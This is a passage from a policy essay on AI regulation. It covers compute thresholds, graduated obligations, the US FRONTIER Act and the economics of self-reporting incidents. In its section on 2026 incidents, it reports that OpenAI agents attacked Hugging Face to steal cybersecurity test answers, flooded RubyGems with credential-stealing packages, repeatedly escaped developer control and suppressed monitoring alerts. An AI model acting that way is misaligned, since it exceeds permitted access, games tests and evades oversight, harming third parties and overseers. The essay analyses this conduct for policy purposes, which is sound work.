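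Apple still sued over the Commission's classification of iMessage as a type of service that the law could cover. The General Court dismissed that claim in July 2026 because the classification alone imposed no duties, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). In the same case, Apple argued that it ran five separate app stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The General Court treated the five stores as one service with one purpose. AI developers might likewise present versions of a model as separate models. The Commission's AI guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

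### Designation below the threshold

Apple's tablet system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, below the threshold for gatekeepers, but the European Commission investigated it and designated it in April 2024. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*, iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, and its number of ordinary users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. The investigation took almost eight months, and the law sets a target of twelve (Pinsent Masons, 2024).

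This power makes stopping just below a threshold less attractive. A developer that stops at T but still has a probability q of being designated can expect to save only (1 − q)·F. In the earlier example, where F was $8 million, developers wanting up to 22% more compute than the threshold would stop at T. If q is one half, that limit falls to 15%. The chance of designation would have to be 75% to halve the original range, to about 10.5%, because the range again depends on a square root. To have that effect, the Commission would have to designate most models just below 10^25 FLOP and justify each decision.

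### Telling honest corrections from delay

| Regime | Who has to make the case | Do duties apply during a dispute? | Can officials designate below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial companies | The council | Yes, but standards for insurers weren't ready | No single line decides |
| Digital Services Act | In Zalando's case, the company whose records were unclear | Yes, unless a court suspends them | No |
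| Digital Markets Act | The company above the thresholds, the Commission below them | After designation, yes, unless a court suspends them; during an investigation beforehand, no | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The developer above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission below it | Apparently yes | Yes |

A company's requests offer some clues to its motives, which are hard to observe. ByteDance asked for a fast ruling, which a company trying to delay wouldn't want, and got one in eight months. But it also asked the court to suspend its designation in the meantime. The court refused in February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application*, so the company gained little from the delay. Complaints by MetLife and Apple led to the correction of what a court or the Commission agreed were mistakes. Both companies also stood to save money, so a financial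 motive doesn't show that a complaint is unfounded.

If duties always apply during a dispute, companies have no reason to stall, but a wrongly designated developer has to pay for compliance it never owed. In the example with duties of $4 million a year, an eight-month dispute would cost it $2.7 million. As a compromise, if a company's arguments are strong enough to prompt an investigation, the Digital Markets Act imposes no duties on the disputed service while the investigation lasts, as with iMessage. A company with weak arguments must comply while it goes to court.

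Speed matters more for AI models than for insurers. The US council took 17 months to designate MetLife after telling it about the review. At recent rates, frontier training compute would grow almost tenfold in that time. If duties applied only after such a process ended, they could come too late, as they would with a delay like France's. A short deadline for the Commission's answer under Article 52 would help both sides, since an honest developer would learn sooner whether it could stop paying to comply.

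## How graduated obligations work and what they cost

Developers have reason to stop short of a threshold, test lightly or dispute a designation when so much changes for them at a single point. Legislators can reduce this incentive and still keep the duties by spreading them over several thresholds.

Under a step schedule, a developer might start publishing reports at one size and start paying for outside audits at a larger one. A ramp works only for duties that can vary in amount. A supervisory fee could rise with training compute, and so could the number of days that outside testers spend with a model, but a requirement to set up a whistleblower channel can't be scaled this way. Legislators can also delay the duties after a developer crosses the threshold, as France's PACTE law does, or attach only cheap duties to the threshold and add costly ones when there is stronger evidence of danger.

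In the earlier worked example, crossing the threshold T costs a developer $8 million, and L, which sets the loss from training a model of the wrong size, is $200 million. Developers that want up to about 22% more compute than T (a range of 0.2 in natural logarithms) stop at T instead. If 40 planned models are spread evenly on a log scale between T and ten times T, three or four fall in this range.

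### Four steps instead of one jump

If the law splits the same duties among four thresholds, each crossing costs $2 million. The range of developers that stop at each threshold is √(2/200), or 0.1, wide. The four ranges add up to 0.4, twice as much as before, so about seven of the 40 developers now stop at a threshold.

Developers that stop short of a threshold give up much less when obligations rise in four steps instead of one jump. With one jump, a developer that stops short cuts its compute by about 10% and loses $2.7 million on average. With four steps, the average cut is about 5% and the average loss is $0.7 million. Twice as many developers adjust with four steps, but their total loss still halves, from $9.3 million to $4.6 million. The value of the duties they avoid also halves, from $28 million to $14 million.

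With n equal steps, the combined range grows by a factor of √n, and both totals shrink by the same factor. Halving the loss again would take 16 steps. The calculation assumes that each threshold is at least 11% above the previous one, since with closer spacing some developers would drop below two thresholds at once.

### A ramp

Suppose instead that the burden rises steadily from nothing at T to $8 million at about 2.7 times T, which is one unit on the natural log scale. Each additional 1% of compute then adds about $80,000. A developer on the ramp reduces its compute until a further small cut would lose it as much as it saves. That happens at a distance below its best size of

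F / (2L) = 8 / 400 = 0.02

All 17 or so developers on the ramp therefore train models about 2% smaller than they otherwise would. Each loses about $80,000, so the total is $1.4 million, roughly 15% of the loss from the single jump.

| Design | Developers that adjust, out of 40 | Average cut in compute | Their total loss | Duties avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of $8 million | 3 or 4 | 10% | $9.3 million | $28 million |
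| Four steps of $2 million | 7 | 5% | $4.6 million | $14 million |
| Sixteen steps of $0.5 million | 14 | 2.5% | $2.3 million | $7 million |
| Ramp from T to 2.7 times T | 17 | 2% | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |

The figures for the ramp ignore small effects at its ends. The ramp starts with a kink at T, so developers that want up to 2% more compute than T stop exactly at T. At the top, developers that would otherwise be up to 1% past the ramp move back down onto it, which leaves a narrow gap just above it. The wage earners who faced ramps after Pakistan's reform left no such visible gaps.

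A ramp also has to be wide enough. One that rose from nothing at T to $8 million at 1.1 times T would be too steep to change any developer's behaviour. No developer would stop partway up, and those wanting up to 22% more compute than T would still stop at T.

Graduated obligations thus reduce the size of avoidance, but not always its frequency. They also make it harder to detect. A regulator with good training records might notice many models just below a cliff, but it could hardly tell that every model under graduated obligations was 2% smaller than its developer had first wanted.

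### Where the duties begin

A legislature that replaces a cliff with steps also has to decide where to put them. Suppose it leaves the first step at T and puts the others at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times T. A developer at twice T then has half the duties it would have had under the single jump. Across the 40 developers, this removes about $85 million of duties, roughly a quarter of the total, even before counting any avoidance. The steps reduce avoidance by only $14 million.

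Placing lighter obligations on a model at 1.2 times the threshold T than on one at four times T may be sensible if the model closer to T is less dangerous. If it isn't, the graduated schedule reduces oversight far more than bunching, where developers stay just below the threshold, ever did.

The alternative is to start the ramp below T. A ramp of the same width centred on T would run from about 0.6 to 1.65 times T, or about 6 × 10^24 to 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP at the EU's upper threshold. The total burden would stay about the same, but some developers that now have none of these duties would take on part of them. Those developers would probably oppose the change more loudly than the larger developers would support it.

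### Costly duties that wait for evidence

Suppose that crossing T costs $1 million for notification and testing, and that the other $7 million is due only if the tests find a dangerous capability. A developer that sees a one in five chance of this expects to pay $2.4 million. It would stop at T only if the compute it wanted was less than about 12% above T, compared with 22% under the original jump.

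This design is least effective for the models of most concern. A developer that privately puts the chance of a bad result at 90% expects to pay $7.3 million, so it would still stay below T if it wanted to use up to 21% more compute than that. The costly duties also now depend on a capability threshold, which leaves room for judgement.

A short delay has almost no effect on these incentives. At 10% interest, postponing a one-time cost of $8 million by 90 days saves a developer about $0.2 million. The delay is meant to give the developer time to hire people and write procedures.

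### The FRONTIER Act's three classes

The most developed step schedule for AI so far is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It divides developers into three classes, and each class has all the duties of the one below it.

| Class | Who is in it | What the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Public report on each new model it releases; incident reports within 72 hours |
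| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Published risk framework; yearly outside audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier, with a report at least every six months |

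An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. A verifier also judges whether a very large developer's framework is good enough, and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The government can order additional assessments at any time.

Sponsors have presented the classes as a way to spare smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues in a statement that tying coverage to heavy spending on AI research lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.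 The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also stressed that an earlier draft would exempt start-ups and open-source developers below the frontier from transparency reporting.

That draft, published in June 2026 as part of a broader bill, had one fewer class. It required independent verification from all large frontier developers, a group that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as largely the same as in the state laws. The July bill requires verification only from the new top class and gives large developers the lighter audit. This splits one jump in obligations into two, with the second at a much higher threshold.

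The bill also delays its obligations. A developer that newly qualifies as large has 90 days to publish its framework, register and arrange an audit, and no developer has to do so until a year after the bill becomes law. A very large developer must retain a verifier within a year after the government licenses the first one with room for clients, or within 90 days of entering the class, whichever is later. The one-year period therefore starts only once a verifier is available, which a fixed date wouldn't guarantee.

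Emergency orders are one way to impose heavy duties only once there is evidence of risk. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days at a time. Violating either could cost up to $10 million a day. A small frontier developer would therefore have light duties in normal times but could face the bill's heaviest restriction if its model turned out to be dangerous.

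The bill is not close to becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

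### The jumps that remain

All three thresholds are still notches. The notch at the lowest threshold is probably the smallest, because a model report and incident reporting cost little for a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP. Crossing it also exposes the developer to emergency orders, but these would be rare. A one in a thousand chance of an order costing $500 million would add only $0.5 million to the expected cost of crossing.

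Avoidance at the highest threshold also looks unlikely. A company that has spent almost $10 billion on AI development in three years is competing to build the best model in the world, so its L is very large. If the earlier model applies to spending as it does to compute, L is $20 billion and verification costs $8 million, only companies within 2% of the threshold would limit their spending to stay below it.

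The middle threshold is more tempting to stay below because a developer must meet both tests to cross it. A lab that had spent $20 billion on AI models but earned only $40 million would remain in the lowest class. It wouldn't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit, though it would still have to report incidents. If it used its models only internally, it also wouldn't have to publish model reports, since those accompany a release. A well-funded lab with patient investors could stay in this position for years by postponing sales, with little harm to itself.

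The spending test counts money spent on security and evaluation as well as training. A developer that has spent $990 million could therefore stay below $1 billion by skipping a $20 million programme of safety tests. Legislators could remove this incentive by excluding such costs. Companies would also have to separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them for customers, and a company with poor records might end up in a dispute like Zalando's.

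In other respects, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is harder to avoid than California's law. It uses revenue from the past 36 months, recalculated every month, so moving a contract from December to January would delay coverage by one month rather than a year. The bill also combines the figures of affiliated companies, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so it is somewhat unclear whether direct subsidiaries count.

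A three-year total also responds slowly to changes in a company's revenue. If revenue doubles every year, the three-year total is 1.75 times the latest year's revenue, so the total would pass $5 billion when annual revenue reached about $2.9 billion. A company whose revenue collapsed could stay in the class for another year or two.

Officials could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. They would have to consider raising them at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering thresholds matters because better algorithms let developers match a model's performance with less compute. If algorithms keep improving models as much as doubling compute every nine months would, then in two years a model trained with about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 10^26 today. Officials are supposed to set the thresholds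 to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, but only Congress could extend them to cover that future model.

The bill also does not let officials designate an individual model below 10^26 FLOP, whereas the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold. A developer that trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could be sure of staying outside the rules. That certainty helps companies plan, but it also makes stopping just below the threshold more attractive.

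### What a single line does better

Under a single threshold, a developer, its customers and its employees can tell whether the duties apply. They know much less if the duties depend on which of several classes the developer is in this month. A continuous formula also makes every error in measuring compute matter a little. On the ramp in the example, a 5% error changes a developer's burden by $0.4 million. At the cliff, the same error usually changes nothing, but it changes the burden by $8 million for a developer close to the line. Developers near a cliff therefore have more reason to argue about how compute is counted.

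Adding thresholds also raises administrative and compliance costs. Slemrod gives administrative cost as one reason a tax system may sort people and goods into a few categories, even though this creates notches. In the example, replacing one jump with four steps saves developers $4.6 million in losses from undersized models. That saving would disappear if legal advice and record-keeping for each of the three additional thresholds cost each of the 40 developers more than about $39,000, which is perhaps a few weeks of a lawyer's time for a large AI company.

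However, this comparison treats the avoided duties as worth exactly what they cost. If the duties prevent harm worth twice their cost, avoiding $28 million of them deprives the public of another $28 million in net benefits, and avoiding $14 million deprives it of another $14 million. Finer steps would then justify considerably more paperwork, provided that the legislature didn't weaken coverage to get them.

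Some safeguards are also useless when only half built. A thief who gets past a company's defences can copy a model's parameters in full, so halving security spending may reduce protection by much more than half. A ramp that required a little security from each developer could cost them money without stopping any thieves. The usual answer is to require such a safeguard in full at its own threshold. This leaves a cliff there, but a smaller one than if every other duty began at the same point. Duties that are useful in smaller amounts can still vary with risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the verifier decides how often to report based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, at intervals of no more than six months.

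More thresholds also give companies more to lobby over. Between June and July, verification moved from the class of large developers to a class that only a handful of companies could belong to. Lobbying may have contributed, or the sponsors may have received good advice. One sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improvements to the draft, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Because officials could only raise the thresholds, companies would always stand to gain from lobbying them, with no risk of a lower threshold.

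A single threshold attracts lobbying too, as the EU's dispute over 10^25 FLOP shows, and each company near it has more at stake than it would near a smaller step. In the example, a developer would save $8 million by persuading officials to move the cliff past it, but only $2 million by persuading them to move one of four steps. Smaller steps also discourage weak legal disputes, because a company has less to gain from winning.

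In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2019) argues that it isn't always bad for firms to stay small to avoid regulation. Exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to them. But Kaplow shows that a firm's incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. It can be too weak because a firm that produces less may also do less harm, and the firm ignores that benefit.

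In the worked example, a developer whose best size is 30% above T crosses it, because staying below would save $8 million but lose $13.8 million. If the larger model, even with safeguards, would cause $10 million more in expected harm than the smaller one without them, the public would be better off if the developer stayed below T. A developer whose best size is 10% above T does stay below it, and gains $6.2 million by doing so. If the larger model with safeguards would have caused $20 million less in expected harm than the smaller one without them, the public is worse off. To judge a threshold, a regulator therefore needs to know how dangerous developers' models are as well as how many developers stay below it.

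### When light duties backfire

Another objection to starting with light duties is that they might make AI less safe than no duties would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen when two companies build a product in turn. A general-purpose developer creates a model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it, for example for medical use, and can add more safety. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the amount of work it does.

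In an invented example of their simplest version, each company receives 2 for every unit of safety in the product, and x units of safety work cost x². Without regulation, each company does one unit of safety work, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company makes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 1.8. The general-purpose developer does nothing, because it can leave the specialist to meet the standard. The specialist does all 1.8 units itself at a cost of 3.24 and is left with 0.36, which is still better than giving up the product. The rule therefore raises the developer's profit from 3 to 3.6 and lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8.

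In this case, any standard between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist would reduce safety. The regulator can avoid this by also setting a standard for the general-purpose developer. If the developer must deliver at least 1.1 and the specialist at least 2.2, the product is safer than without regulation and each company makes 3.19. Both gain because each can rely on the other to meet its standard. Laufer and colleagues find a similar result when products differ in performance as well as safety.

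The model, which has no size thresholds, is a warning about whom to regulate first. A schedule that imposed duties on companies adapting AI models before it reached the original developers could backfire in this way. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act both put duties on the original developers from the lowest step, and the EU does not treat most companies that modify an AI model as providers in their own right. Neither therefore has the arrangement that fails in the model, but a legislature that graduated the duties of adapting companies and original developers separately would need to watch for it.

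### Cheaper compliance

Legislators could also leave the thresholds alone and wait for compliance to become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will soon do much of the work AI regulation requires, such as running evaluations, compiling transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and notifying regulators. The two disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both think automation would make that choice less painful.

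They distinguish administrative costs, which come from producing and processing paperwork, from substantive costs, which come from changing the product itself. Suppose that $6 million of the $8 million in the example goes on tests and reports, and the rest on changes to the model and a later release. If automation cut the cost of tests and reports by 90%, the jump would fall to $2.6 million, and only developers who wanted up to 12% more compute than T would stop there. Even if the tests and reports were free, the jump would still be $2 million. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect considerable costs to remain, whereas the legal scholar Paul Ohm has predicted that compliance will soon cost almost nothing.

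Automation would help small developers most, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over a large business. That would weaken one of the main reasons for having several classes of developer.

Developers that expect compliance to become cheaper also have a reason to delay crossing the threshold. A developer that expects the added compliance cost of crossing to fall from $8 million to $2.6 million next year could save $5.4 million by waiting. This would mainly tempt developers behind the frontier.

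O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This form of delayed entry depends on the cost of compliance instead of a date. A legislature would avoid burdening young companies too early and would have no reason to delay passing the rule, since the duties would begin only when compliance had become cheap.

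But someone would have to decide when the trigger had been reached, and developers, who know most about what their systems can do, would gain from a late decision. Dangerous capabilities could also arrive before compliance becomes cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves call the timing of regulation one of the hardest questions in AI policy, because acting late means accepting harms that earlier rules might have prevented. A trigger would suit routine reports better than security against theft, because a dangerous model needs that security from the day it exists, whatever the cost.

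## Do milder consequences bring more candid reports?

One argument for graduated obligations is that a developer will be more open about a worrying result if it brings one small extra duty instead of a whole block of them. However, regulators want developers to look for problems, report them and fix them, and milder consequences can affect each of these differently. A promise not to fine companies that report might persuade a developer to disclose an incident it already knows about, without giving it any reason to watch its models more closely or pay for repairs.

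### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which regulators catch only some offenders. Let R be the total cost of reporting, S the total cost if someone else uncovers what a company kept quiet, and q the chance of that happening. A company that cares only about its costs reports if

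R ≤ q·S

Suppose an AI developer finds that one of its agents has escaped from a test environment. Reporting this would cost the developer $3 million in penalties, extra work and lost sales. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $10 million. Silence therefore costs $2 million on average, less than reporting, so the developer keeps quiet. A regulator could make reporting the less expensive choice in three ways.

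| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $2 million |
| Milder consequences for reporting | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 30% | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost of being caught rises to $15 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The cost of reporting a bad result includes the cost of any duties that follow. If the result triggers all $8 million of duties from the earlier examples, and being caught hiding it costs $20 million, the developer reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 40%. If the result triggers only the first of four $2 million steps, a 10% chance is enough. The required chance of discovery falls in proportion to the jump in duties, while the range of developers that stop short of a compute threshold shrinks only with the square root of that jump. Graduated obligations could therefore increase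 candour more than they reduce bunching.

But the gain is largest for mild findings. A result serious enough to take the developer up all four steps still costs $8 million to report. The developer could also save $6 million by describing it as one that reaches only the first step.

### A reason not to look

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied the fumes from its brewing and found far more pollution than regulators had known about. It told the state of Colorado, which demanded about $1 million in penalties. Other companies could conclude that they were better off not knowing how much they polluted.

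Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, argue that companies need an incentive to test for violations as well as one to correct them, and that the usual remedies fail to provide both. Suppose a factory has an even chance of having a leak. Checking costs $50,000 and repairing a leak costs $200,000. If there is a leak, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding it and would impose a $1 million fine. A factory that doesn't check would pay an average of $50,000 in fines. One that checks, and repairs any leak it finds, would spend an average of $150,000, even if the regulator promises not to fine it. Immunity isn't enough here because the factory still has to pay for the check and any repair.

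Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the company looked for problems. If the fine were $4 million for a factory that hadn't checked, or had checked and done nothing, not checking would cost $200,000 on average, and checking would be cheaper. Regulators often can't observe this effort, so they may have to rely on signs of it, such as whether the company disclosed and corrected the problem. An AI regulator could do better if it had access to a developer's logs, which record the tests the developer ran and how long they took.

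### What outsiders can infer from silence

Suspicious customers can also make companies disclose, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981. Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If customers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, everyone above 50 publishes. The silent ones then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too, and so on until only the very worst have no reason to publish.

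This argument fails if customers don't know whether a developer has a score, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half of the developers have run the test, nobody outside can tell which half, and untested models are as safe on average as the rest. Developers with scores below about 41 can then stay silent and pass for untested. If 90% have run it, only those below about 24 can. Requiring every developer to state which tests it ran would make silence about the results much harder to excuse.

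California and New York both require summaries of risk assessments and their results, but neither state specifies which tests a developer must run, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Incident reports have the same weakness, because a developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have been looking for them.

### What companies confessed to the EPA

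Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, promptly disclose and correct them, and prevent them from recurring. If a company meets these conditions and found the violation through systematic checks, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found it by chance, the agency reduces that part by 75%. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

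By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In a survey that year, 88% of respondents said they would use the policy again. But the economist Sarah Stafford notes in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* that the survey covered only a few companies, all of which had disclosed violations, and didn't analyse why they had checked themselves.

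In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002; journal version 2004), Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues found that companies typically disclosed minor violations, such as failures to file reports. The companies may have hidden serious violations, or their audits may not have looked for them. Either way, the thousands of disclosures don't show that the policy uncovered much pollution.

The threat of discovery, as well as leniency, seems to encourage disclosure. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations than rarely inspected ones. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities disclosed more after recent enforcement action, and also where they had immunity for what they disclosed. These findings suggest that companies respond to both sides of the inequality, reporting more when silence is riskier and when reporting has milder consequences.

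Regulators also inspected facilities less after those facilities had disclosed violations. That gives a company a reason to disclose a small violation to keep inspectors from finding a larger one. But Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators therefore seem to have been right to trust them on the whole. It is less clear that disclosure caused the improvement, because managers who had already decided to clean up would be more likely to both disclose violations and improve.

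### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975 and passed it to the space agency NASA a year later, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the organisation that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots the regulator has found in violation of the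 rules in the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Like the environmental disclosures, they rarely describe serious harm, since most concern mistakes and near misses. But a near miss can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, as United's near miss could have done, while a late form usually reveals little about pollution.

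Pilots also have reasons for candour that AI developers lack. They share the danger with their passengers, and they mostly report as individuals, to protect their own licences. An AI engineer who reports an escaped agent exposes an employer and perhaps several colleagues, and gains no comparable protection.

### AI incident reports in 2026

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Evidence about how AI developers respond is therefore very recent and comes from a few cases.

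Some features of the new laws should make reporting less risky for developers. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymous annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

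But California's reporting duty didn't apply to the best-known incident of the year. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law and AI explains why in work published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Three of SB 53's four categories of incident apply only after serious harm has happened. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

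OpenAI nevertheless told the public and the EU's AI Office. This is weaker evidence of voluntary candour than it seems, because another company already knew about the attack, so q in the formula was close to 1. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

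OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It didn't report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, according to LawAI. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, damage to property seems to count only if it is physical. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

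On 16 November California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general also cites OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

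The case could make other developers more or less willing to report. The prosecutor used OpenAI's published findings against it, which makes reporting look riskier. But the prosecutor also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding details from investigators, which makes silence look riskier too. The standard penalty is small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, or $400,000 in total if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

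*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, before the lawsuit. LawAI recommends that every autonomous cyberattack by a model, and every escape from its developer's controls, be reportable even if no one is harmed. It would also require developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a wider duty to report would otherwise give them more reason not to look. California already has a similar problem. Large developers decide how thoroughly to assess the risks from internal use, so they can tell the state less by examining their models less.

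New York's deadline discourages another kind of deliberate ignorance. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, but New York's 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Under New York's rule, a developer therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Employees therefore have a large effect on q, the chance of discovery. In the first example, tips that raised q from 20% to 30% would do as much as cutting the cost of reporting by a third.

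SB 53 bars retaliation against whistleblowers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law probably wouldn't protect a salesperson who learned that the company had hidden an incident. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

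The fines themselves provide little motivation unless discovery is likely. Suppose a developer caught hiding an incident has to bear the cost of reporting it anyway, plus a fine P. Replacing S with R + P in the formula shows that it reports if

R ≤ P·q / (1 − q)

With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, a developer reports only if doing so costs $250,000 or less. That limit rises to $1 million at a 50% chance and $4 million at 80%. Reputational damage from the concealment itself would add to the penalty, and for a large developer it might matter much more than the fine.

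SB 53's ban on misleading statements is useful when the law requires a developer to say something specific. Otherwise, the developer's safest course may be to say little, or to promise little in its framework.

A dispute over OpenAI's precautionary decision to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity shows how a candid statement can create legal risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that rating. Whether or not the allegation is correct, it relied on OpenAI's own rating, and the watchdog would have had a much harder case to make if OpenAI had declared the model just below High.

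### Letting companies choose how to be regulated

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer starts from the problem that regulators often can't observe companies' true costs or daily behaviour, and that companies, knowing this, act strategically. Fryer mentions working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms had made more meritocratic choices than human judgement alone. Such anecdotes can't show how often companies do this.

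Fryer proposes offering companies a menu of regulatory contracts, designed so that their choices reveal how risky they are. *WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of Fryer's article, gives an example with two tracks. On one, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance duties. On the other, it can keep its secrets but faces strict liability, so it pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless.

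Suppose an audit costs $0.5 million, and a company pays a further $10 million if the auditor finds that it is hiding a serious danger. The auditor would find such a danger in 80% of risky companies and in no safe ones. A safe company causes $1 million of harm on average and a risky one $5 million.

| | Open to an auditor | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | $0.5 million | $1 million |
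| Risky company | $8.5 million | $5 million |

The safe company chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, so the regulator learns which is which without having to ask.

The menu works less well if companies don't know how risky they are, which the summary acknowledges is true of some start-ups. Strict liability also fails when damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $50 billion with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage creates an expected cost of $5 billion, but expects to pay at most $0.5 billion. It could therefore gain by accepting strict liability in exchange for secrecy, and the regulator would know least about the companies it was most worried about. A legislature adopting this menu for frontier AI would need to require some basic safeguards and incident reports on both tracks.

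### Does leniency make developers careless?

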